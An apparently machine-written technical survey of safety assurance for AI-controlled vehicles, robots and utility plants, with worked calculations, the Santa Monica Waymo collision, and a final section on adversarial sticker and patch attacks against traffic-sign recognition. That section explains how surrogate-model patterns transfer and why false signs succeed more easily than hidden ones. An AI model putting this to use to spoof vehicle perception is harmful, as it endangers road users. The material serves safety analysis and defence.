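# Safety Assurance for AI in Vehicles, Factories and Utilities: Human Override and Adversarial Errors

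## Machines controlled by AI and the basic terms of safety engineering

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a machine is unlikely to injure people or damage property, before it enters service and while it is in use. Engineers developed its methods for machines that followed written rules. Today, software that learned its behaviour from data steers cars, guides robot arms and advises the operators of water and power plants. This software can produce a wrong output even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Someone may also cause a wrong output on purpose. People who can stop or overrule the machine provide one protection against injury from such outputs, and automatic limits that block unsafe commands from any source provide another.

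Engineers call these machines cyber-physical systems, meaning systems in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of how to assure and regulate automated driving, also includes the operators and users who interact with the equipment. In factories and utilities, the hardware and software that monitor and control the equipment are called operational technology (OT).

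### The control loop

A cyber-physical system runs in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the light reaching a camera or the pressure in a pipe. Software turns the measurements into an estimate of the world, and a decision stage compares that estimate with a goal and selects an action. An actuator, such as a brake, motor or valve, carries out the action. The physical system responds (the car slows or the tank fills), which changes what the sensor measures next.

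*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) works through this loop for automated emergency braking. The estimate might hold the position, outline and motion of every nearby car and cyclist. The decision stage uses it to predict whether a crash is coming, and if so the car brakes, even against the driver's wishes. If the estimate leaves out a cyclist, the car does not brake for them. If it contains a "ghost", an object that exists only in the software, the car may brake hard on an empty road with traffic behind it. Neither braking nor holding back is safe in every situation, so the designer cannot solve the problem by always choosing the output that looks cautious.

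Rueß and Burton also state the requirement formally. Suppose engineers can identify a set S of safe states, the "safety envelope". Emergency braking, EB, is then safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in S leaves the car in S. The formula refers to the real state of the car and the road, but the software has only an estimate of that state, so a proof about the braking logic protects the cyclist only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

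In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active, within stated conditions. Rueß and Burton wrote in 2022 that these systems used learned software mostly for sensing, with neural networks detecting and classifying objects. More conventional software usually did the planning, though some planners also learned their strategies. An end-to-end network doesn't separate sensing from planning in this way, but maps sensor data directly to driving commands.

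A robot cell is the guarded area in which an industrial arm works. AI may locate the parts the arm is to grip and the people it must not hit. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the example of a model that uses readings from a distance sensor to work out how close an operator may safely come. If someone later speeds the machine up, the permitted distance becomes too short, although neither the sensor nor the model has changed.

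In a water or power plant, AI tends to sit further from the actuator. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives a map of it. The map follows the Purdue model, a ranking of plant equipment and networks from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to level 5 (business networks):

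- At level 0, field devices supply the data on which models train.
- At level 1, some of the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves carry light, pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies or to keep the process in a known safe state.
- At levels 2 and 3, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations.
- At levels 4 and 5, large language models and AI agents work on business processes, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

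Much of this software advises a human operator, so a bad recommendation affects a pump only if the operator believes it and acts on it. The agencies want owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic terms come from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic equipment. Harm is physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a controlled machine, a hazard is usually a state, such as a robot arm moving at full speed while the gate of its cell is open, and it exists whether or not anybody walks in.

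Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers need a way to compare the risk from a robot arm that bruises a hand every month with the risk from one that might kill someone once in a century, but the definition does not prescribe a formula, such as multiplying probability by severity. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe machine can still carry some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art.

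Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out, for example by using a lighter or slower robot arm. Then they add guards and protective devices, and finally they rely on warnings and instructions. The second step includes safety functions, which bring a hazard under control. For example, a switch that cuts the arm's power when the gate opens performs a safety function. Process plants often put such functions in a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that shuts the process down when a limit is crossed. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on these functions working correctly.

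It therefore matters whether the AI runs the machine or is part of its protection system. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted grades the AI's role from A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where strict separation keeps the AI from affecting any safety function. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. For example, if an AI controller runs a boiler closer to its pressure limit, the emergency shutdown is needed more often and has more chances to fail.

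### Four sources of dangerous behaviour

An arm can swing towards a worker for quite different reasons, and the reason determines which remedy works. The car industry has gone furthest in separating them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, includes an overview that assigns each cause of a hazardous event to a standard. Transferred to a robot cell, the main ones look like this:

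| Source | Example in a robot cell | Matching standard for road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | A relay contact welds shut, and the arm keeps its power when the gate opens. | ISO 26262 |
| Design fault | A programmer enters the stopping distance of an older, slower arm. | ISO 26262 |
| Insufficient performance without any fault | A camera and a person detector, both in perfect order, miss a worker who is crouching. | ISO 21448 |
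| Deliberate manipulation | Someone wears a printed pattern that makes the detector miss people. | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The scope of ISO 21448 formally excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers and all cybersecurity threats.

ISO separates cases like the missed worker from design faults because the remedies differ. It concedes that the miss could also be called a design fault, since better engineers would have built a better detector. ISO 26262 assumes that a machine's intended function is safe and covers faults that make the machine depart from it. The detector that missed the crouching worker did not depart from its intended function, so a search for a fault will find none. Engineers have to look instead for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness, such as an unusual posture or low sun in the lens.

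Some triggering conditions are known, and designers can work around them or restrict where the machine operates. For unknown conditions, designers can at best argue that they are rare. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to set a numerical threshold for "rare enough", and they think some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in any complex system. Deliberate manipulation makes the problem worse because an attacker may not need a new weakness, only a triggering condition that rarely occurs by chance but that the attacker can produce at will.

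### Why learned components strain functional safety

Functional safety developed to address random hardware failures and design faults because that was how older machines failed. When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers worried that parts would fail at random. They can measure how often parts fail, and they can add a second channel that takes over when the first breaks. This redundancy can be defeated by a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several protections together. PI Process Instrumentation's *Glossary of Terms* (2010) gives errors in manufacture, installation and maintenance as examples of such causes.

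Software made design faults a central concern. A bug produces the same failure every time the same conditions occur, so identical copies of a program fail together. To guard against such faults during development, engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, then review and test. As Rueß and Burton describe it, engineers could list the ways each hardware or software component might fail and follow each failure through the system to the dangerous action it would cause.

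Machine learning removes much of what that procedure needs, starting with a prior specification. Developers choose training data and a measure of error, and the desired behaviour is only implicit in those choices. No document states what the detector should do about a crouching worker, so engineers have no requirement to trace or test against. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the wider problem that people never manage to specify everything they intend a system to do. The gap widens as the environment becomes less predictable and as people hand decisions to machines.

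With a neural network, engineers also lose the ability to add a safeguard against one risk and check it alone, as they can in conventional software. If the developers of a person detector add pictures of crouching workers to the training data, they can't be sure how the finished model will change, and it may get worse at detecting people who stand behind glass. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards treats this as a separate problem from the limits of testing, which are also serious. Testers of an ordinary program can work out where to probe because its structure matches the structure of the problem, at least roughly, but a neural network's structure mostly does not.

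Engineers can use existing standards to review the software libraries, compiler and processor beneath a neural network, but they cannot interpret the large set of learned numbers that determines whether the network classifies a shape as a person.

This does not apply to everything labelled AI. If a model is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify its learned parameters, existing standards can cover it, and the technical report places it in Class I. Class II technology needs methods beyond those standards. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models, including those that detect pedestrians, are likely to fall into Class II or Class III, so it is unclear whether adequate methods exist for them. Some functional safety standards forbid AI.

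### Terms for errors and protections

Five terms recur wherever engineers discuss attacks on AI-controlled machines and the defences against them.

- An *adversarial error* is a wrong AI output that someone caused by choosing or altering what the system receives. Every component may be working exactly as built when it happens.
- *Human override* is any means by which a person stops, replaces or reverses an AI decision. A worker who hits the emergency stop uses one, and so does a driver who takes back the steering wheel.
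- A *bypass* is the deliberate disabling of a safety function. Maintenance crews have legitimate reasons for it, such as testing a pressure sensor without shutting down the plant, but the hazard has one guard fewer until someone restores the function.
- A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks the AI's output during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe commands. It can be much simpler than the AI, because checking that an arm stays below a speed limit is easier than planning its path.
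- A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The same arm in a hall open to visitors would need a new argument, since the old evidence concerned trained staff.

Process engineers often use "override" and "bypass" interchangeably. PI Process Instrumentation defines a bypass as an action to "override, defeat, disable or inhibit" a safety function. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which explains terms from the process-industry standard IEC 61511, lists the two words under a single entry. Yet their effects are nearly opposite, because human override takes control away from the AI while a bypass removes a protection. A rule that operators may "override the system at any time" would reassure an AI policy specialist but alarm a chemical engineer, who would read it as permission to disable safety functions.

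### Safety and security

In this field, safety means protecting people and property from the system, while security means protecting the system from attackers. CISA defines security as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A boiler with no relief valve is unsafe even if nobody can break into its controller. A robot cell with good physical guards but a default password is insecure, and it is safe only until somebody uses the password to change how the arm moves.

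An adversarial error is a problem for both security and safety, since an attacker causes it and it may injure someone. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards distinguishes malicious inputs that break the running software, for example by causing a buffer overflow, from inputs that make a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Established IT security standards cover the first kind, but the report describes existing standards and best practice as insufficient for the second. If somebody puts a sticker on an object in front of a camera, a security team may find no intrusion and a safety team may find no fault.

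How much protection to add depends on who could attack and who would be harmed. According to the report, developers may sometimes leave protection out when the only possible victims are the attackers. This exemption will seldom apply to cars or robots, because they can hit passers-by and people working nearby.

Safety and security can also conflict, and the report leaves that conflict to be settled at the level of the whole system. For example, safety requires that anyone within reach of an emergency stop be able to press it immediately, without a password, but a control that lets any visitor halt a production line looks like a security weakness.

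## How an AI decision causes injury or damage in vehicles, factories and utilities

A wrong AI output causes harm only after an actuator turns it into motion, heat or pressure. People are injured if they are within reach and nothing removes the energy in time. The severity depends mostly on how much energy the machine holds and how many seconds pass between the error and the contact. For example, the same missed detection can be harmless at low speed and fatal at high speed.

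An output that comes too late is also a wrong output. If a detector checks for pedestrians ten times a second and misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive images before finding them, it has found them one second late. A test that checks only whether the detector found the pedestrian would still count this as a success.

### Vehicles: what one second costs

Take an automated car travelling at speed v. Between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the brakes bite, the car covers a distance v·t, where t is the combined delay of the sensors, the software and the brake system. The brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a. It needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed on the way, so it covers v²/(2a) while braking. The stopping distance is the sum of the two parts:

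d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 10 m during a 0.5 s delay before the brakes act, then 28.6 m while braking firmly at 7 m/s², for a total of 38.6 m. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the car stops 11.4 m short of it.

If the software instead detects the obstacle one second late, the car covers 30 m before it brakes, which leaves 20 m. Brakes remove energy in proportion to braking distance, so the speed u at the obstacle follows from u² = v² − 2as, where s is the distance left for braking. Here u² = 400 − 280 = 120, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. It would have stopped in another 8.6 m, but it still has over half its original speed because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows.

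| Detection late by | Result with the obstacle at 50 m | Share of the car's energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 11.4 m short | none |
| 0.5 s | Stops 1.4 m short | none |
| 0.6 s | Hits at 2.8 m/s | 2% |
| 0.7 s | Hits at 6 m/s | 9% |
| 1 s | Hits at 11 m/s | 30% |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 16 m/s | 65% |
| 2 s | Hits at 20 m/s, without braking | 100% |

A detection delay of up to 0.57 s causes no collision, because the car has 11.4 m to spare. Each further tenth of a second adds 7% of the car's original kinetic energy to the collision. A test team that tried only delays of up to half a second would see no collisions and might conclude that the car tolerates late detection well.

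Speed affects the outcome more than the software does. At 10 m/s, the same car with the same one-second error stops after 22.1 m, well short of the obstacle. On a wet road where the tyres allow a deceleration of only 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 60 m to stop even if the detector works perfectly. How quickly a detector must respond therefore depends on the car's speed and the road surface.

If the car brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react before braking equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less.

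### The Santa Monica collision

A collision in Santa Monica, California, provides real values for these quantities. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old pupil near an elementary school. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes, used video from a school camera and the car in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

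The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) on a dry road in daylight, past a queue of five vehicles that faced the other way. The child got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked, and the area around its front right headlight hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The NTSB gives no impact speed in this account and had not yet determined a probable cause.

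Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) announced the collision, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph, while at 14 mph it still has two thirds. If the car and the modeled driver both brake at 7 m/s², the difference in impact speed comes entirely from the car starting to brake roughly 0.3 s earlier.

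In Waymo's comparison, the car's starting speed is fixed at 17 mph, but the software chose that speed too. By a rough calculation from the impact speed formula, slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes energy proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while a car at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose. A car at 15 mph that saw the child from the same place, with the same delay and equally hard braking, would therefore have stopped before the point of contact. This calculation uses rounded company figures and ignores the child's own movement, so it can't establish what would have happened. It shows that driving 2 mph slower can matter more than any plausible improvement in the detector, which could not have seen the child through another vehicle.

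NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation of this decision on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It is examining whether the car used appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how the system behaves in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. Its summary mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and places the child behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described vehicles queuing at a stop sign. Either scene would give a careful driver reason to expect a child to step out.

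Nothing published so far shows that the AI misperceived anything. The child had only minor injuries because the car was slow and braking had removed most of its kinetic energy before impact. After the collision, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. Unlike the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, this car had no safety driver. At 7 m/s², the braking lasted about 0.7 s, which was too short for anyone in Michigan to step in.

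### Factories: how far away a person must be

In a robot cell, a worker may stand one step from the arm. Engineers therefore calculate the protective separation distance, which is how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before contact. The rules for this distance used to be in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) moved most of that specification into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, which covers the distance in a mandatory annex.

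Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from the 2016 specification:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. If nobody measures the person's speed, the usual assumption is a walking pace of 1.6 m/s.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to slow down.
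- Ss is how far it moves while slowing down.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor notices it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of a robot working close to people, gives 0.1 s for that robot's arm to react to a stop command and another 0.43 s for it to come to rest. In that time, the person covers 1.6 × 0.53 = 0.85 m. The robot covers 0.1 m before it starts to slow and, if it slows evenly, another 0.22 m before it stops. Together, these distances come to about 1.16 m, before any allowance for C, Zd and Zr.

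If the person detector responds 0.5 s late, the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed during the delay, and the gap closes by 0.5 × (1.6 + 1) = 1.3 m. The required distance more than doubles, to 2.46 m. If the engineer who laid out the cell did not know about the delay, the robot will still be moving when it reaches the person.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a minimum separation distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common industrial arm, at a maximum speed of 5 m/s. This figure leaves out C and Zd, which depend on the sensor, and allows only 50 mm for the arm to stop. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in the given 0.1 s would travel 250 mm, so the true minimum at full speed is probably nearer 0.44 m, before adding C and Zd.

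With AI, the sensor can account for most of the delay before a machine responds. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the delay for four kinds of neural network that locate people in images from a depth camera. The robot's controller switched on a lamp, the vision computer had to detect the lamp and process an image, and timing ended when the robot had slowed to its permitted speed. The longest delays occurred when the lamp lit just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

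| Method | Worst delay | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | Error allowance for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose estimation (finds the joints) | 0.305 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| Body recognition (draws a box round the person) | 0.370 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m |
| Body segmentation (outlines the person) | 0.559 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m |
| Body-part segmentation (outlines each limb) | 0.812 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The network with the smallest depth error was also the slowest. Pose estimation looks best when the two distances are added, but it had trouble with body parts that were partly out of view, as often happens when a worker bends over a machine. Bricher and Müller used older networks and an older graphics processor, so current equipment may well be faster. They also tested only one person on one task, and they say that the work is a feasibility study and that the system is not a certified safety device.

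The other reported problem is that the recognition network failed to find a person at all in certain poses, and faster processors won't solve this. An engineer can make up for a known delay by adding distance, but no added distance is enough if the detector never finds the person, because nothing then triggers the robot to slow down.

Factories still have an economic reason to want such detectors. In a test in which the robot tightened three screws on an engine block, a cycle took 27 s with a conventional laser scanner and 22.8 s with the best network. The scanner treats any approaching object as a person, so the robot also slows down for a passing trolley. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose to save that time by using thermal cameras to tell people from vehicles and allowing vehicles a shorter distance from the robot. But such a system could mistake a worker for a vehicle and apply the shorter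 distance to a person, an error the scanner can't make because it doesn't classify objects. Clothing, helmets and goggles also weaken the heat signal the cameras rely on.

Engineers can also let a robot touch people if they reduce its energy. Bricher and Müller measured the force and pressure of collisions, then slowed their arm from 1.6 m/s to between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s near a person, depending on the body part. At 0.1 m/s the arm has 1/256 of the kinetic energy it has at full speed. The danger also depends on what the robot holds. ISO points out that a small hot bolt can be harmful while a large box of paper tissues is not, so its standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to the whole application.

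In January 1979, the arm of an automatic parts-retrieval machine struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The machine, which did not use AI, was making its normal movement while he was in the way. An AI-controlled arm that fails to detect a worker would injure them in the same way.

The separation formula assumes that engineers know how long a machine takes to stop, which is harder to establish for walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the related formula for light curtains (sensors that trip when something crosses a beam) to a humanoid. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. It may also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The study therefore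 restricts the robot's route and speed and uses the longest measured stopping time, but does not claim that the resulting distance is certified. Cutting the power, the standard safety response for a fixed arm, may make a humanoid fall on someone.

### Utilities: process safety time

People usually have more time to respond in water, power and chemical plants. Engineers measure this time as the process safety time, the interval between a fault and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. In the simplest case, it equals the remaining margin divided by the rate at which the process uses up that margin.

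Suppose a faulty command leaves the inlet of a water tank open, and the level rises by 1 mm per second. If the top 1.2 m of the tank is empty, it overflows after 20 minutes, so an operator has time to walk over and close a valve. Now suppose that cooling fails on a vessel that normally runs at 8 bar and becomes dangerous at 10 bar, and the pressure rises by 0.05 bar per second. The vessel reaches 10 bar in 40 s, which is the process safety time. An automatic shutdown set to trigger at 9 bar does so after 20 s, which leaves 20 s for its logic to respond, its valves to move and the pressure to stop rising. An operator who needs two minutes to find the cause will be too late to prevent the accident.

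A wrong AI output can start such a fault, for instance by closing a cooling valve. AI can also shorten the process safety time without making an error in the usual sense. If an optimiser sets the vessel to 8.5 bar because it works more efficiently there, the process safety time falls from 40 s to 30 s. The shutdown still has 20 s, so the time for the ordinary controls and the operator to correct a fault before the shutdown has to act falls from 20 s to 10 s. The change would appear as a gain in an efficiency report, and nobody would notice the lost time until something else failed.

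Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that the risk from an AI system depends more on what it is allowed to change than on how capable it is. A highly capable model that can only advise may mislead someone, while a mediocre model that can change a reactor's setpoints, the target values for its controllers, acts on the reactor directly. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, also notes that a runaway reaction escalates in the same way whether an operator, a software defect or an AI decision causes it. Engineers can therefore calculate the time available to respond without knowing which of these will be the cause.

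The plant-level map by CISA and its partner agencies helps sort applications by that authority. The last two columns below are an interpretation of the map's examples.

| Plant level | Does AI advise or control? | How a wrong output reaches the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, sensors and actuators | Neither; the devices supply data | Bad readings mislead the models above |
| 1, local controllers | It can control, for example by balancing loads | Directly, within one control cycle |
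| 2, supervision of one process | It advises, mainly through alerts | An operator acts on a false alert or gets none |
| 3, supervision of the site | It advises on maintenance and operation | Staff put off a repair or choose a poor setting |
| 4 and 5, business networks | It advises or runs business workflows | Through plans and schedules, usually over days |

Having an operator check the AI's advice helps when the advice is strange, but helps much less when the AI gives no advice. In the tank example, the 20 minutes start when the inlet opens, even if the anomaly detector misses it and nobody notices. The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead to accidents.

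Errors in maintenance advice take the longest to cause harm. The agencies work through a fictional case in which AI is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk they list is that the owner might replace parts too early. It seems worse for the model to miss a failing generator, because the owner then loses the 30 days of warning and may not learn of the fault until the generator breaks.

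At level 1, events unfold at the speed of the process. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". AI may also be too slow for the strict timing that some plants require, and sending data to a cloud service and back adds delay. In the vessel example, 5 s of extra delay would use a quarter of the time left after the shutdown limit is reached.

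AI directly controls some industrial processes, but it is hard to tell how many. The December 2025 map can't be used to count them because it mixes established uses with potential ones. In 2022 two Japanese companies, Yokogawa and JSR, let a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The agencies also expect equipment makers to sell more devices with AI that can change how a process is controlled. In June 2026 Koelemij, drawing on professional experience rather than a survey, wrote that most industrial AI still only gave advice, that some systems were becoming semi-autonomous, and that lower costs and higher output would push owners to give AI more autonomy.

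### The sectors compared

The energies differ by many orders of magnitude. A two-tonne car at 20 m/s carries 400 kJ. Twenty kilograms of robot arm at 1 m/s carry 10 J, but the motors can keep pressing after contact, so they can injure a trapped hand far more than 10 J would. A boiler holding 10 tonnes of water at 180 °C must lose about 3.4 GJ to cool to 100 °C, more than 8,000 times the car's energy.

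| | Automated vehicle | Factory robot | Water, power or chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Under a second to a few seconds | Usually under a second | Seconds to hours; days for maintenance |
| Energy | Hundreds of kilojoules, rising with the square of speed | Joules to kilojoules, plus the continuing force of the motors | Up to gigajoules, stored as heat, pressure or chemicals |
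| People exposed | Passengers and anyone on or near the road | Mostly trained adults at work | Staff, neighbours and everyone who depends on the supply |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, but not in fast traffic or with a person under the car | Usually, but not if the arm is pinning someone or the robot has to balance | Often only as a planned sequence |

The number of people exposed also depends on how many machines share the same software. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of Waymo's system as the car in Santa Monica. A flaw in how that system chooses its speed near schools would be present in every car that runs it.

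Stopping causes the most trouble in utilities. A stopped car has no kinetic energy, but a chemical reactor keeps producing heat after its controller shuts down and may need pumps and cooling for hours. If a power station disconnects from the grid, other stations must make up the missing power within seconds. A waterworks that stops pumping can't overdose its customers with chlorine, but it may leave a hospital without water. Even on the road, a vehicle must stay stopped until the danger has passed. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then started moving again with her underneath.

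## Adversarial errors in what vehicles and robots perceive

An attacker can cause an adversarial error without touching the machine, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The risk depends on how often these attacks work on real machines. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers measure success at different points between the sensor and the brakes.

### From edited images to printed stickers

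Let x be an image, stored as a long list of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and let f be the network that gives it a label. An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a limit low enough that a person would give both images the same label. Researchers often measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model gives.

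One common explanation for such changes is that even a small image contains many numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose the network's score for "stop sign" behaves roughly like a weighted sum. If an attacker shifts every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and always in the harmful direction, the 150,528 tiny effects add up. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so a test with noisy images can miss the weakness.

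An attacker can also change a few pixels a lot. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·q, where q is a pattern and the mask m is 1 inside a patch and 0 everywhere else. The limit here applies to the area of the patch, and the change inside it can be any strength.

On a road, the attacker can change only the objects in front of the camera, not the image itself. A sign that is 200 pixels wide at 5 m is 20 pixels wide at 50 m, so an adversarial pattern has to work at very different sizes. It also has to work from the side, in shade, and after a printer has altered its colours. Fine detail is lost under these conditions, so physical patterns tend to be large and plainly visible. Instead of keeping the change small, attackers try to make it look harmless, for instance like graffiti.

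Attackers usually don't have access to the neural network in a car, because carmakers don't publish their networks. Without that access, an attacker has to develop an adversarial pattern on a public substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the car.

### Thirty tests on four production cars

For years, most evidence on transfer came from testing patterns on academic networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They name five recent car models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but tested only four, to keep readers from knowing for certain which manufacturers the results concern.

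Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which makes five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the team tried three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers, and developed each method on two surrogate models. The team ran each of the resulting 30 combinations three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 m from the sign and approached at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. Without stickers, every car recognised its signs in every run.

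The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

| Method (year) | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
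| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The method with the best published record worked on none of the cars, although its inventors had reported success against one commercial vehicle. The only two successful attacks were against the stop-sign recognition of a single car, which still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. An academic transfer rate therefore predicted very little about whether an attack would succeed or fail on a particular car.

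The team seems to have reproduced the methods well, although none of the inventors had released code. On the kind of network each method was built for, the team's versions did about as well as the originals or better (60.5% against 63.5% for RP₂, 84.5% against 60.5% for SIB, and 98.7% against 98.8% for FTE).

The small number of runs is a more serious limit. A sticker that worked half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing three runs in a row, so a single zero in the results is weak evidence about the car tested. But 28 zeros together are strong evidence that these attacks rarely transfer, at least at 5 mph in good light. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model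 from each of four brands.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide and easy to fake

To find out why the stickers did so badly, the team tested how the cars store signs. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. In three of the four cars, the software kept the sign in memory until the car had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one image to the next, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

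This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has several opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at opportunity i with probability pᵢ. A single detection is enough for the car to store the sign, so a hiding attack has to succeed every time. If the opportunities are independent,

P(real sign stays hidden) = ∏pᵢ

A false sign has to register only once:

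P(false sign appears) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If a vehicle has 20 independent opportunities to detect a sign, a sticker that hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time must work all 20 times, so it succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A false sign that registers with probability 0.1 each time has to register only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A researcher who averaged over single images would have rated the sticker nine times as effective as the false sign.

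Successive images aren't independent, because a sticker that works in one image will probably work in the next, which looks almost the same. If all 20 opportunities succeeded or failed together, the two probabilities would stay at 90% and 10%. Real cars lie between full independence and this case, so the formulas show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Wang and colleagues calculate the number of opportunities as d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. With d = 50 m and t = 1 s, a car has about 22 opportunities at 5 mph and about three at 35 mph. A sticker with p = 0.9 then hides the sign 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph. The slow approach on the roof therefore made the attack harder, and the same stickers might do better at normal speeds.

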